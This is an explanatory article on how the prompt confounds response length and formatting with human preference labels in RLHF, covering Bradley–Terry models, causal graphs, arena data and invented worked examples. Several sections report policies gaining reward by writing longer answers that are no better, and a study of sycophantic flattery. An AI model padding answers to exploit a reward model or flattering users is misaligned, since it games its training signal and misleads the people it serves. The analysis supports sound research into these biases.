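# How the prompt confounds response style and human preference labels

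## Preference data, reward models and the causal terms

Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, partly on human judgements of which of two answers is better. These judgements often favour the longer answer, or the one with more lists, headings and bold text. Some of that pattern may be a simple preference for length and formatting. Some of it comes from the prompt, the text a user sends the model. A request for a detailed guide draws long answers and also leads people to judge those answers by their detail, so length and approval can be correlated even if nobody values length itself. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Correcting a model for long-windedness requires knowing how much of the pattern comes from the prompt, because correcting for all of it would also shorten answers that should be long.

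### From one prompt to a trained model

The training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

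One of Lambert's examples starts from the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. One answer here is a single sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark bedroom. Another has a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for daily habits and a closing rule in bold. A rater reads both and picks one, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. The rater may be a paid worker, a chatbot user who is shown two answers side by side, or another language model, which costs less than a cent per label where a human costs a dollar or more. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer won. The winner only has to be better than the other answer, so it may still be incorrect.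 The label also doesn't include the rater's reason, so if the long answer about sleep wins, we can't tell from the label whether the rater liked the extra advice, the layout or the length.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with labels, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

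P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the rater has a 50% chance of preferring each. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the chance that the rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%; a difference of 2 gives about 88%. A's reward minus B's equals the log-odds of preferring A, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt (the prompt offset) cancels.

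Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each label the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer already leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1. The correction to the reward model is also larger when the chosen answer trails.

A reward model can learn to reward length without anyone intending it. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of the comparisons in a data set, and a reward model's only input was which answer was longer. Its average loss would be lowest if it gave the longer answer a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Real reward models take in the whole text, but training still pushes them to use length wherever it helps predict the label.

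In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. No human needs to read the answers at this stage, so a bonus for length applies across prompts, including those where a rater would have wanted a single line.

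### Length bias

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, define length bias as the tendency of reward models to score longer answers higher even when they are no more informative or relevant. In training, the policy can then gain reward by producing longer answers that are no better.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that scores climbed steeply with length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried to measure how much of the reward gain from RLHF came from longer answers. On WebGPT, a collection of long-form questions with human preference labels, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To separate out the gain that didn't come from length, they sorted answers into buckets 20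 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bucket. This within-bucket rise made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of dialogues with machine-made labels and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where answers were close to the length limit from the start. The 2% is shaky because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same buckets. With a stronger penalty, which kept answers nearer their old length, the WebGPT share was 15%.

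In their second experiment, which is harder to explain away, they replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models, which may themselves be biased toward longer answers. But choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the length-only policy's.

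Better reward models have not eliminated the problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, against a recent and highly ranked reward model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic test of chat quality, the average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. When they instead scaled the reward down according to an answer's length relative to other answers to the same prompt, the model scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the extra length had no measurable benefit on this test. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, training without this adjustment lowered the score on a second test, AlpacaEval, from 40.1 to 33.9, while answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

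Reward models can also be biased against longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took school maths problems and paired an incorrect answer with a correct one, in either a concise version of about 170 words or a padded version of about 480. Padding should not affect how often the correct answer scores higher, but it did in all five reward models they tested. The oldest model scored padded answers too generously. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised padding so much that they ranked some incorrect answers above correct ones.

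The problem is also hard to prevent. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, describes reward models that favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. It reports that fixes made before training often failed to keep length bias out of training, so the developers watched for answers that grew longer without any gain in task success and recalibrated the reward model when they found them.

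### A causal graph for preference labels

These experiments vary or track length and look at the score. Most preference data offer no such control, so we have to work out what a correlation between length and the label means. A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each thing it directly affects, helps with this. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) draw arrows from the prompt and the two answers to two unobserved rewards in the rater's mind, and from those rewards to the label. Kim and colleagues further divide an answer into content and length.

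In a causal graph of preference data, the prompt affects the content of both answers and their style, meaning features of form such as length, lists, headings and bold text. For example, a model writes more when asked for a proof than when asked to name a capital city. The prompt also affects the rater's standard, meaning what the rater looks for. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) expresses this standard as weights on qualities such as accuracy, coherence and length, which vary with the prompt and the answers being compared. Arrows run to the label from the rater's standard and from the style and content of both answers. A correction for length bias targets the arrow from style to label.

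The effect of private tutoring on exam marks can illustrate the terms used with such a graph. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Earlier attainment is a confounder here, since struggling pupils are more likely to have a tutor and to get low marks. A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Practice is a mediator here, since tutoring gets a pupil to practise and practice raises marks. An *effect modifier* changes the size or direction of an effect. Earlier attainment may also be an effect modifier, if an hour of tutoring does more for a struggling pupil than for a strong one. Some invented figures for 200 pupils show earlier attainment in both roles.

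| Pupils | With a tutor | Without a tutor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 80 pupils, average mark 60 | 20 pupils, average mark 50 | +10 |
| Strong | 20 pupils, average mark 82 | 80 pupils, average mark 80 | +2 |
| All | 100 pupils, average mark 64.4 | 100 pupils, average mark 74 | −9.6 |

Tutoring helps every kind of pupil in the table, yet pupils with tutors score almost ten marks lower overall. The bottom row mixes the effect of tutoring with the effect of earlier attainment, because most pupils with tutors were already struggling. Conditioning on earlier attainment means comparing pupils within one row. Attainment does not vary within a row, so it cannot make tutoring and marks vary together, and the path from tutoring back to attainment and on to marks is blocked. The path through practice stays open, as it should, because practice is part of how tutoring works. Also holding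 practice fixed would remove some of the effect being measured.

In preference data, the prompt is a confounder, like earlier attainment. A prompt that asks for five worked examples leads a model to write a long answer containing them, and the rater approves of the examples. Length is then correlated with approval through the prompt and the content, even if the extra words had no effect of their own. Conditioning on the prompt blocks that path. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar raise another case, in which medical experts ask niche questions, receive answers full of technical detail, and happen to like such detail. If the rater's expertise affects the answers only through the prompt, conditioning on the exact prompt blocks this path too, but grouping prompts by broad topic may leave it partly open.

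The buckets in the study by Singhal and colleagues hold length fixed but let the prompt vary. Before training, a 200-token answer was unusual and may well have come from a question that called for that length, but after training such answers were ordinary. A bucket could therefore contain different questions before and after training, in which case the change in reward within it partly reflects that difference.

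Content can mediate the effect of length on the label, as practice can mediate the effect of tutoring, because a longer response has room for more facts. Holding content fixed leaves only the effect of length itself, which is what most people mean by length bias.

Shen and colleagues instead call length itself the confounding factor, because it interferes with learning what raters really want. If a confounder is defined more strictly as a common cause, length would qualify only if it affected both content and label. When the question is how length affects the label, length is the cause under study, not a confounder. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) differs more fundamentally, because it rests on the assumption that artefacts in an answer, including verbosity, are independent of the prompt. If the prompt does not affect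 style, it cannot confound style and label. This assumption is reasonable for padding that a model adds to everything it writes, but not for total length, which depends partly on what the user asked for.

The prompt can be an effect modifier as well as a confounder. For example, two hundred extra words may improve a how-to guide but spoil the answer to a yes-or-no question. Both problems are addressed by conditioning on the prompt, but in different ways. To remove confounding, a developer compares answers within one prompt or one kind of prompt. This can still produce a single average effect of length. In the tutoring table, the average over the two equal groups is +6, which is free of confounding but wrong for both kinds of pupil. To account for effect modification, the developer lets the estimated effect of length differ between kinds of prompt. A developer who only removes confounding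 will deduct the same amount from the reward for every extra word in both the how-to guide and the yes-or-no answer.

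## How difficulty, task type and requested detail affect answers and ratings

Three characteristics of a prompt are likely to affect both the form of an answer and its rating. *Difficulty* is how likely a capable person or model is to get the answer wrong. *Task type* is the kind of work the user wants, such as looking up a fact, translating a paragraph or writing code. *Requested detail* is how much an answer must contain to be complete, whether the user states it ("in two sentences") or implies it.

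Difficulty, task type and requested detail often vary together. Analysing a market is harder than looking up a date, is a different type of task and needs a longer answer. But a hard prompt can have a very short answer. *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) tested five language models on 607 maths problems that experts wrote to be too hard for the leading models of late 2025. The answer to each problem is a single whole number, yet GPT-5 failed in 42% of its attempts and GPT-4.1 in 86%. An easy prompt can also need a long answer. Writing out the times tables up to twelve takes only basic multiplication, but a complete answer has 144 entries.

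| | Short complete answer | Long complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Name the capital of France | Write out the times tables up to twelve |
| Hard | Find the whole number that solves an olympiad problem | Prove the result, showing every step |

Studies don't always separate difficulty from requested detail. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a study of how people use AI for simple tasks, pairs an easy and a difficult version of each task. In one pair, participants name the colour that results from mixing white and black, or from mixing six other colours. The six-colour question is harder, but its answer is still one colour. In another pair, they name one Olympic medallist or five, and naming five mostly requires writing more. Participants spent longer on the difficult version of all but one task, but we can't tell from completion time alone whether they were thinking harder or writing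 more.

### Difficulty

When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure its difficulty by how often models fail. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each maths question from the same model. They called the question easy if all ten were right, hard if all ten were wrong, and medium otherwise. A question can therefore be hard for one model and easy for another. Cabrera and colleagues averaged failures over five models, which gives each problem a single score, but that score depends on the five models chosen.

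Many prompts have no single right answer, so researchers need another measure of difficulty. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study of conversations with an AI assistant, sorts tasks into six levels of complexity, from remembering to creating, which is close to sorting them by task type. AlpacaEval's correction for length includes an estimate of each instruction's difficulty. Prompt length is a poor substitute for these measures. Cabrera and colleagues found that models failed more often on longer problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

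Harder questions can make answers both longer and worse. Su and colleagues tested two small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, correct answers averaged 2,460 tokens for one model and 2,907 for the other, while incorrect answers averaged 6,106 and 6,521. Hard questions drew both longer working and more errors, so length and error would be correlated even if extra working never misled a model. Difficulty therefore makes length look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of requests for a detailed guide.

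To hold difficulty fixed, Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question from shortest to longest. One model, DeepSeek-1.5B-Distill, was most accurate on its second-shortest answers to MATH questions and on its fourth-shortest answers to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The other, DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview, was most accurate on its shortest answers to MATH. Accuracy generally fell among the longest answers, so difficulty does not explain the whole pattern. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a similar result for the hardest level of MATH, where reasoning models were more often right in their shorter attempts at a question. This comparison doesn't establish that extra length causes errors, because a model may write more after it has made a mistake.

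Su and colleagues also stopped every answer at about 8,000 tokens. An answer that hits this limit usually has no final result and is marked wrong, which raises the average length of wrong answers. The limit is probably not the main reason wrong answers are longer, because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern in nearly all the models it covers, including at lengths well below the maximum.

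Length does not always rise with difficulty either. DeepScaler averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both models always got right and 2,833 on those that only it always got right, which suggests that it wrote more for somewhat harder questions. But it wrote less on questions that neither model ever solved (5,846 tokens) than on questions that it solved at least once and the other model never did (6,646). Su and colleagues call this underthinking. The correlation between difficulty and length may therefore weaken or reverse once a question is too hard for a model to solve.

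These token counts mostly measure intermediate reasoning, which many chat products hide or collapse, so a model may use 6,000 tokens and then show the user one number. The analysis uses correctness as its outcome and doesn't include the length of the visible answer or human ratings.

The effect of difficulty on ratings is harder to document. A preference label only ranks two answers, so it can't show whether ratings fall on hard prompts. Arenas, websites where users compare answers from two anonymous models, partly solve this problem. AI Engineer's report on a 2026 conference notes that users of one such site, Arena, can mark both answers as bad, and that these votes measure dissatisfaction that rankings miss. There should be enough votes to compare dissatisfaction by difficulty, since LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* puts hard prompts at 37% of the recent total.

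No good data exist that record absolute ratings, prompt difficulty and answer length together. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons would supply absolute ratings, but *Working with AI* (2025), which uses such feedback from Microsoft's Copilot, warns that people who do some kinds of task may be more critical than others. A low approval rate on hard prompts could then reflect stricter users as well as worse answers. For now, the claim that difficulty lowers ratings is an inference from correctness. Hard prompts produce more errors, and raters presumably mark down the errors they notice. But they may miss many errors on the hardest prompts, where checking an answer takes the most expertise.

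### Task type

Task type is different from subject. A medical prompt may ask for a fact, a summary or advice, and each has its own conventions of length and layout. *Search Arena*, by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), has the fullest evidence on length. For seven weeks in 2025, they ran an arena for language models that can search the web, and collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. Users voted on answers to their own prompts, so they knew what the answers were for. To check that people weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

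Three of the researchers read 100 of the prompts and drew up nine categories of intent, including factual lookup, analysis, explanation and creative generation. They then had the language model GPT-4.1 label the whole set, and compared its labels with human ones on 150 prompts in English, Russian and Chinese. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.812 when each prompt could have both a main and a secondary intent. Between human annotators, kappa was 0.79 by this lenient measure but 0.65 for the main intent alone. Many prompts evidently fall between categories, which would tend to blur any differences between the categories.

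Answer length varied widely with the prompt's intent. Answers to factual lookups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for analysis and 423 for creative generation.

Miroyan and colleagues measured how length relates to votes by adding the normalised difference in length between the two answers to a Bradley–Terry model. Its coefficient was 0.334 over the whole data set and 0.156 for lookups. A one-unit increase in this difference raises the chance that an otherwise undecided voter prefers the longer answer from 50% to about 58% overall and about 54% for lookups.

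Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users prefer less verbose answers to lookups than to other prompts, but their result doesn't show that users wanted short answers. The lookup coefficient is smaller but still positive, so the longer answer tended to win there too. The overall coefficient of 0.334 also includes lookups, which make up about a fifth of the data set, so the comparison is not between lookups and everything else. When the researchers fitted each intent separately, the coefficient was statistically significant for every intent and smallest for lookups. The size of the difference also depends on the units. If they normalised length separately within each intent, one unit would be fewer words for lookups, whose answers are shorter, and the difference per word would be smaller.

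Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, so longer answers may have won because they contained more facts or sources. Users favoured answers with more citations, even citations irrelevant to the claims they followed, and lookup answers had fewer citations (5.7 on average) than recommendations (6.9). A smaller length coefficient for lookups could therefore mean that extra words bother people more in those answers or that they add less of what people like.

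Average answer lengths show what models write, which may be far more than a task needs. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured the excess directly with a benchmark called YapBench. It has 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough:

- 60 are empty or ambiguous, such as a row of dots or the single word "help", and call for a brief request to clarify.
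- 126 are factual questions with one short answer, such as who wrote *1984*.
- 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote a baseline answer, the shortest that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They trimmed each baseline and dropped or rewrote prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. A model's excess on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond the baseline, or zero if it writes fewer. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the baseline is the single character "0", so a 147-character answer about pressure and impurities has an excess of 146. The score for a category is the median excess over its prompts. The results for five of the 76 models show how much this score varies.

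| Model | Ambiguous prompts | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |

Many models added the most unnecessary text to requests for one-line code, usually headings, explanations or a second copy of the command. But Grok 4 added almost nothing to its code answers and a good deal to its factual answers, while most of GPT-5's padding was in answers to ambiguous prompts. Because the effect of task type on length varies by model, a length correction fitted to one model's answers may not suit another's.

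YapBench has no human votes, so it doesn't measure whether users would mark answers down for excess length. A learner, for example, might welcome a sentence on what a command does. The benchmark also has no prompts that need a long answer, so a model could currently score well by answering every prompt briefly. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such prompts as a control.

### Lists, headings and bold text by task type

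The best data on formatting by task type come from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of its votes on 116 models. The study counted bold passages, headings, list items, code blocks and emoji in each answer, then added the differences between the two answers to a Bradley–Terry model that also accounts for each model's strength. With all tasks pooled, one standard deviation more bold text went with 19.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 9.1% for headings and 6.6% for lists. Code blocks showed no clear association, at 0.8%.

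They then used French keywords to sort the opening prompts by task and fitted each task separately. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Task | Votes | Bold | Headings | Lists | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | +7.3%* | +14.4%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | +9.6%* | +3.8% | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +6.3% | +2.5% | +13.1%* |
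| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7%* | +10.2% | +2.0% | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −0.7% | −1.6% | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +3.0% | +12.1% | +23.2%* |

Code blocks are the clearest case of the prompt as an effect modifier. Responses with code blocks won more often on coding prompts and less often on writing prompts, and these opposite associations offset each other in the pooled estimate, which is near zero. A reward model with a single coefficient for code blocks would be wrong for both tasks. The association between bold text and wins seems more uniform across tasks, with a negative estimate only for translation, where the interval includes zero.

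These estimates are rough because nobody has validated the keyword rules and about a third of prompts matched none of the named tasks. The high figure for code blocks in translation may come from technical prompts that the rules misfiled. Zilinskas and colleagues report nine tasks and five features, which give 45 intervals. About two would exclude zero by chance, but 17 do, so chance can't explain the whole pattern, though it could explain individual cells. The estimates by task also don't adjust for answer length. In the pooled data, the figure for bold fell from 20.4% to 11.0% once the model included length and measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. The 38.9% for advice may therefore partly reflect longer answers that happened to contain more bold text.

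In the same data, Zilinskas and colleagues found that length was more strongly associated with winning among short answers than among long ones. One standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. The Search Arena finding that length counts for less on lookups is therefore hard to explain simply by lookups having short answers. A likely reason for the pattern is that the shorter half, which includes answers of up to about 690 tokens, mixes lookups with prompts that needed longer answers than they got. If so, answer length is a poor guide to what kind of prompt the user sent.

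*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compares the preferred and rejected answers in a second large data set of human preference labels. It finds a similar pattern in formatting, though it sorts prompts by domain.

| How much more the preferred answers contain | General | Science and maths | Code | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 8.7% | 10.6% | 19.4% | 3.6% |
| Bold markers | 52.2% | 43.3% | 64.7% | 76.5% |
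| List items | 14.3% | 18.0% | 31.8% | 6.9% |

Prompts in other languages show the smallest gap in length but the largest in bold text, so correcting for length alone would leave most of the formatting pattern in place. The percentages for bold text are also calculated from low counts, such as 3.0 markers against 1.7.

Modest differences like these can grow in training. The developers trained one reward model on the three English groups and another on the multilingual group, then used each to train Llama-3.3-70B. Average answers on Arena Hard grew from 3,020 to 10,203 characters with the English reward model, but fell slightly to 2,946 with the multilingual one. The developers suspect that the preference for longer answers in the English data caused the increase. The English and multilingual data also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the mix of prompts in a preference data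 set can determine whether a trained model becomes long-winded.

Neither data set shows what formatting does by itself, because the better-formatted answer may also have better content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small test in which two people each compared 30 pairs of answers with equivalent content, one formatted and one in plain prose. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time. With only 60 verdicts, that is compatible with no preference, and the two people agreed on barely more than half of the pairs. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs favoured formatting by 17 to 40 percentage points more than the people did. Formatting by itself is therefore likely to have a larger effect on preference labels when such models supply them.

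Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers. Nobody seems to have done this separately for each task type with enough readers to detect a difference. Until someone does, the figures by task show how formatting is associated with winning, but it is unknown how much of that association is caused by formatting itself.

### Requested detail

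A user can request detail openly, by asking for five examples or a two-sentence summary, or leave it to be inferred. A program can check whether an answer has five items, but deciding how much detail an implied request calls for takes judgement. YapBench's baseline is one way to make that judgement, but Borisov and colleagues kept only prompts on which reviewers could agree about the minimum. Someone who asks how to prepare for a first marathon might want a paragraph or a 16-week plan, so no single baseline would suit everyone who asks.

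A model that follows instructions writes more when the prompt asks for more detail. The request also affects the rating, because it changes what counts as a complete answer. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* instructs its automated judges to consider whether an answer is complete, follows the user's instructions, and gives enough detail without being too verbose. To earn the top score, an answer must do what the user asked without unnecessary information, and what counts as unnecessary depends on the request.

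A harder problem makes errors more likely but does not necessarily change how much the user wants to read. A complete answer to each of the 607 maths problems is one number, whether a model fails on it rarely or always. A length correction that allowed longer answers on every hard prompt would therefore reward padding on the hard ones, and a correction that shortened answers to every easy prompt would cut off the times tables, which are easy but long. Of the three characteristics, requested detail most directly affects the appropriate length, meaning the length that best serves a given prompt.

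Of these three factors, requested detail has the least evidence. Neither Search Arena nor Compar:IA labels prompts by how much detail they request, so their results don't show how the preference for length changes when a user asks for more. Task type is the nearest substitute, but requested detail varies widely within each type. For example, coding prompts include requests for a one-line command and requests for a complete program. The program requests draw longer answers, and raters expect them to, so comparing answers only within the coding category would leave some of the confounding in place.

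## What comparing two answers to the same prompt removes

Preference labels allow a closer comparison than sorting prompts by task type, because both answers respond to the same prompt. A rating of a single answer doesn't include this comparison.

### Single ratings

In this example with invented figures, raters score four answers out of ten, two to a lookup prompt and two to an analysis prompt.

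| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 50 words | 8 |
| Lookup | 150 words | 9 |
| Analysis | 300 words | 5 |
| Analysis | 400 words | 6 |

On each of the two prompts, the longer answer has 100 more words and scores 1 point higher. But a straight line fitted to all four answers falls by about 0.9 points per 100 words, so a developer who saw only the pooled scores would conclude that raters dislike longer answers.

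The pooled slope is a weighted average of two slopes. The slope within prompts is +1 point per 100 words. The slope between prompts comes from their averages: lookup answers average 100 words and 8.5 points, and analysis answers average 350 words and 5.5 points, so the score falls by 1.2 points per 100 words. The weights are the shares of the variation in length that lie within prompts (14%) and between them (86%):

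0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × (−1.2) ≈ −0.9.

The slope between prompts reflects whatever makes analysis answers score lower, such as more errors or stricter raters, not how an answer's score changes when the answer gets longer. Subtracting the shorter answer's length and score from the longer answer's on each prompt measures that change. Both prompts show a difference of 1 point for 100 words, which recovers the slope of +1. A regression that gives each prompt its own starting level produces the same result.

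Reversals like this also occur in real data. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tests whether a score computed from attention heads, which are small components inside a language model, tracks unfairness or merely length. The answers came from prompts worded to draw terse, verbose or step-by-step responses, with average lengths from about 10 to 384 tokens. The correlation between length and the score was −0.758 over all answers, but it changed sign when the prompt was held constant. Prompt wording explained 64% of the variance in the score, compared with 43% for length. The score didn't use human ratings, but the same arithmetic applies to human preference labels.

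The prompt's effect on single ratings varies a good deal between data sets. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, analysed four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest therefore achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one, much less than the overall correlation suggests.

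*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports much smaller shares for human ratings of helpfulness. Differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variance in HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers, and almost none in its successor, HelpSteer2. If average ratings hardly differ between prompts, the slope between prompts is close to zero, and pooling would weaken the slope within prompts without reversing it. The reversal in the illustration is therefore worth checking for in single ratings, but its likelihood depends on the data set.

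### How the prompt offset cancels

Each score in the illustration is the sum of a prompt offset and 1 point per 100 words. The offset is 7.5 for the lookup and 2 for the analysis. In the Bradley–Terry model, such an offset has no effect on the label. Let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt x alone, and add it to the reward for every answer to that prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

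r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The probability of preferring A depends only on this difference, so neither that probability nor the training loss changes. If the four scores were rewards, a rater would prefer the longer answer 73% of the time on both prompts, even though lookup answers score 3 points higher on average.

The same subtraction removes anything else that raises or lowers both answers equally. For example, a difficult topic may make both answers worse by the same amount, or a strict rater may mark everything down. If the users on hard prompts are stricter, that would distort a comparison of approval rates, but it doesn't distort preference labels unless those users also weigh the two answers differently.

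*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference labels without a separate reward model, proves two more general results. The first extends the cancellation to rankings of any number of answers. The offset multiplies the top and bottom of each probability by the same factor, exp(c(x)), which divides out. The other result concerns the trained model. In RLHF with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

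π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. An offset multiplies this quantity by exp(c(x)/β) for every answer to the prompt. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the extra factor disappears again. A high offset on prompts that call for long answers thus gives the ideal policy no reason to write more.

Because the offset cancels, it can't be recovered from preference labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that labels can identify the difference between two rewards, given assumptions such as no unobserved confounders, but not either reward by itself. A reward model that gave the analysis answers 105 and 106 would fit the labels exactly as well as one that gave them 5 and 6.

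### When prompt features could be ignored

If prompt offsets cancel, it may seem that a reward model trained on pairs needs no information about the kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out when this would be true. They divide whatever affects the reward into features of the prompt alone, such as its topic or task type, and features of the answer in its context, such as correctness, style and length. Suppose the two groups have additive effects:

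reward = f(answer features) + g(prompt features).

Both answers have the same prompt features, so g cancels and the label depends only on the two answers' values of f. A reward model could therefore leave out the prompt features without losing anything. It would still need the prompt as input, because whether "Paris" is correct depends on the question.

They argue that the effects are rarely additive. For example, they suggest that the best level of conciseness differs between summarisation and creative writing, though they don't measure this. In the French arena data, code blocks were associated with more wins on coding prompts and fewer on writing prompts. If these associations reflect what raters prefer, no single function f could produce both.

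A slightly fuller equation shows what remains after subtraction. Let L be an answer's length in hundreds of words and q the quality of its content, and let the effect of length, b, depend on the prompt:

r(x, y) = c(x) + b(x) · L(y) + q(x, y).

Subtracting the reward for B from the reward for A gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = b(x) · (length gap) + (quality gap).

Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the offset c(x), but the prompt can still affect every remaining term. It can change how much length matters and how much the two answers differ in length and quality.

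### When the effect of length varies

Suppose, as another invented example, that 100 extra words raise the log-odds of winning by 1 on how-to prompts and lower them by 1 on yes-or-no questions. The two kinds of prompt are equally common, and one answer is always 100 words longer than the other. The longer answer wins 73% of the how-to comparisons and 27% of the yes-or-no comparisons, which is 50% overall. A Bradley–Terry model with one length coefficient for all prompts would estimate it at zero, which is wrong for every prompt even though each comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

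The estimate also depends on how much the answers differ in length. If the gap were 300 words on how-to prompts and stayed at 100 on yes-or-no questions, the single coefficient would be about +0.5 per 100 words. The how-to comparisons would count for more because their gaps are larger, even though nothing about the raters had changed. Two arenas with identical users could therefore report different length coefficients because they host different models.

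*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, shows how much the correlation between response length and judged sycophancy can vary by type of prompt. Across 1,200 responses, the rank correlation was +0.178, but it was +0.548 for prompts that applied pressure from an authority, +0.510 for unethical proposals and −0.163 for prompts in which users sought praise for themselves. The last was negative because the most flattering replies to those prompts were short and effusive. The judges scored single responses, and the study notes that longer responses may contain more flattery, so these figures don't isolate a preference for length among the judges. But the negative correlation would be hard to reconcile with a uniform bias towards length.

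A regression that lets b(x) differ between kinds of prompt still leaves out the quality gap.

### When the longer answer is also better

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stronger and a weaker model answer the same prompts. On easy prompts, their answers are equally long and equally good. On hard prompts, the stronger model writes 200 more words, and its content is better by 2 logits (units of log-odds). Length itself has no effect on raters.

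| Prompts | Length gap | Quality gap | True effect of length | Stronger model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 words | 0 logits | 0 | 50% |
| Hard | 200 words | 2 logits | 0 | 88% |

A regression that sees only the length gap and the label will fit these data perfectly by crediting length with 1 logit per 100 words. In general, with the quality gap left out, a linear regression of the log-odds on the length gap estimates

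b + Σ(length gap × quality gap) / Σ(length gap)²,

where the sums run over the comparisons. The extra term is zero only if the length and quality gaps are unrelated. Here it is (200 × 2) / 200², or 0.01 logits per word.

Although every comparison in this example stays within one prompt, difficulty is still a confounder because it affects one model more than the other. Pairing removes only the part of difficulty that affects both answers equally. A developer who subtracted 1 logit per 100 words from the reward would erase the stronger model's whole advantage on hard prompts, even though that advantage came entirely from its content.

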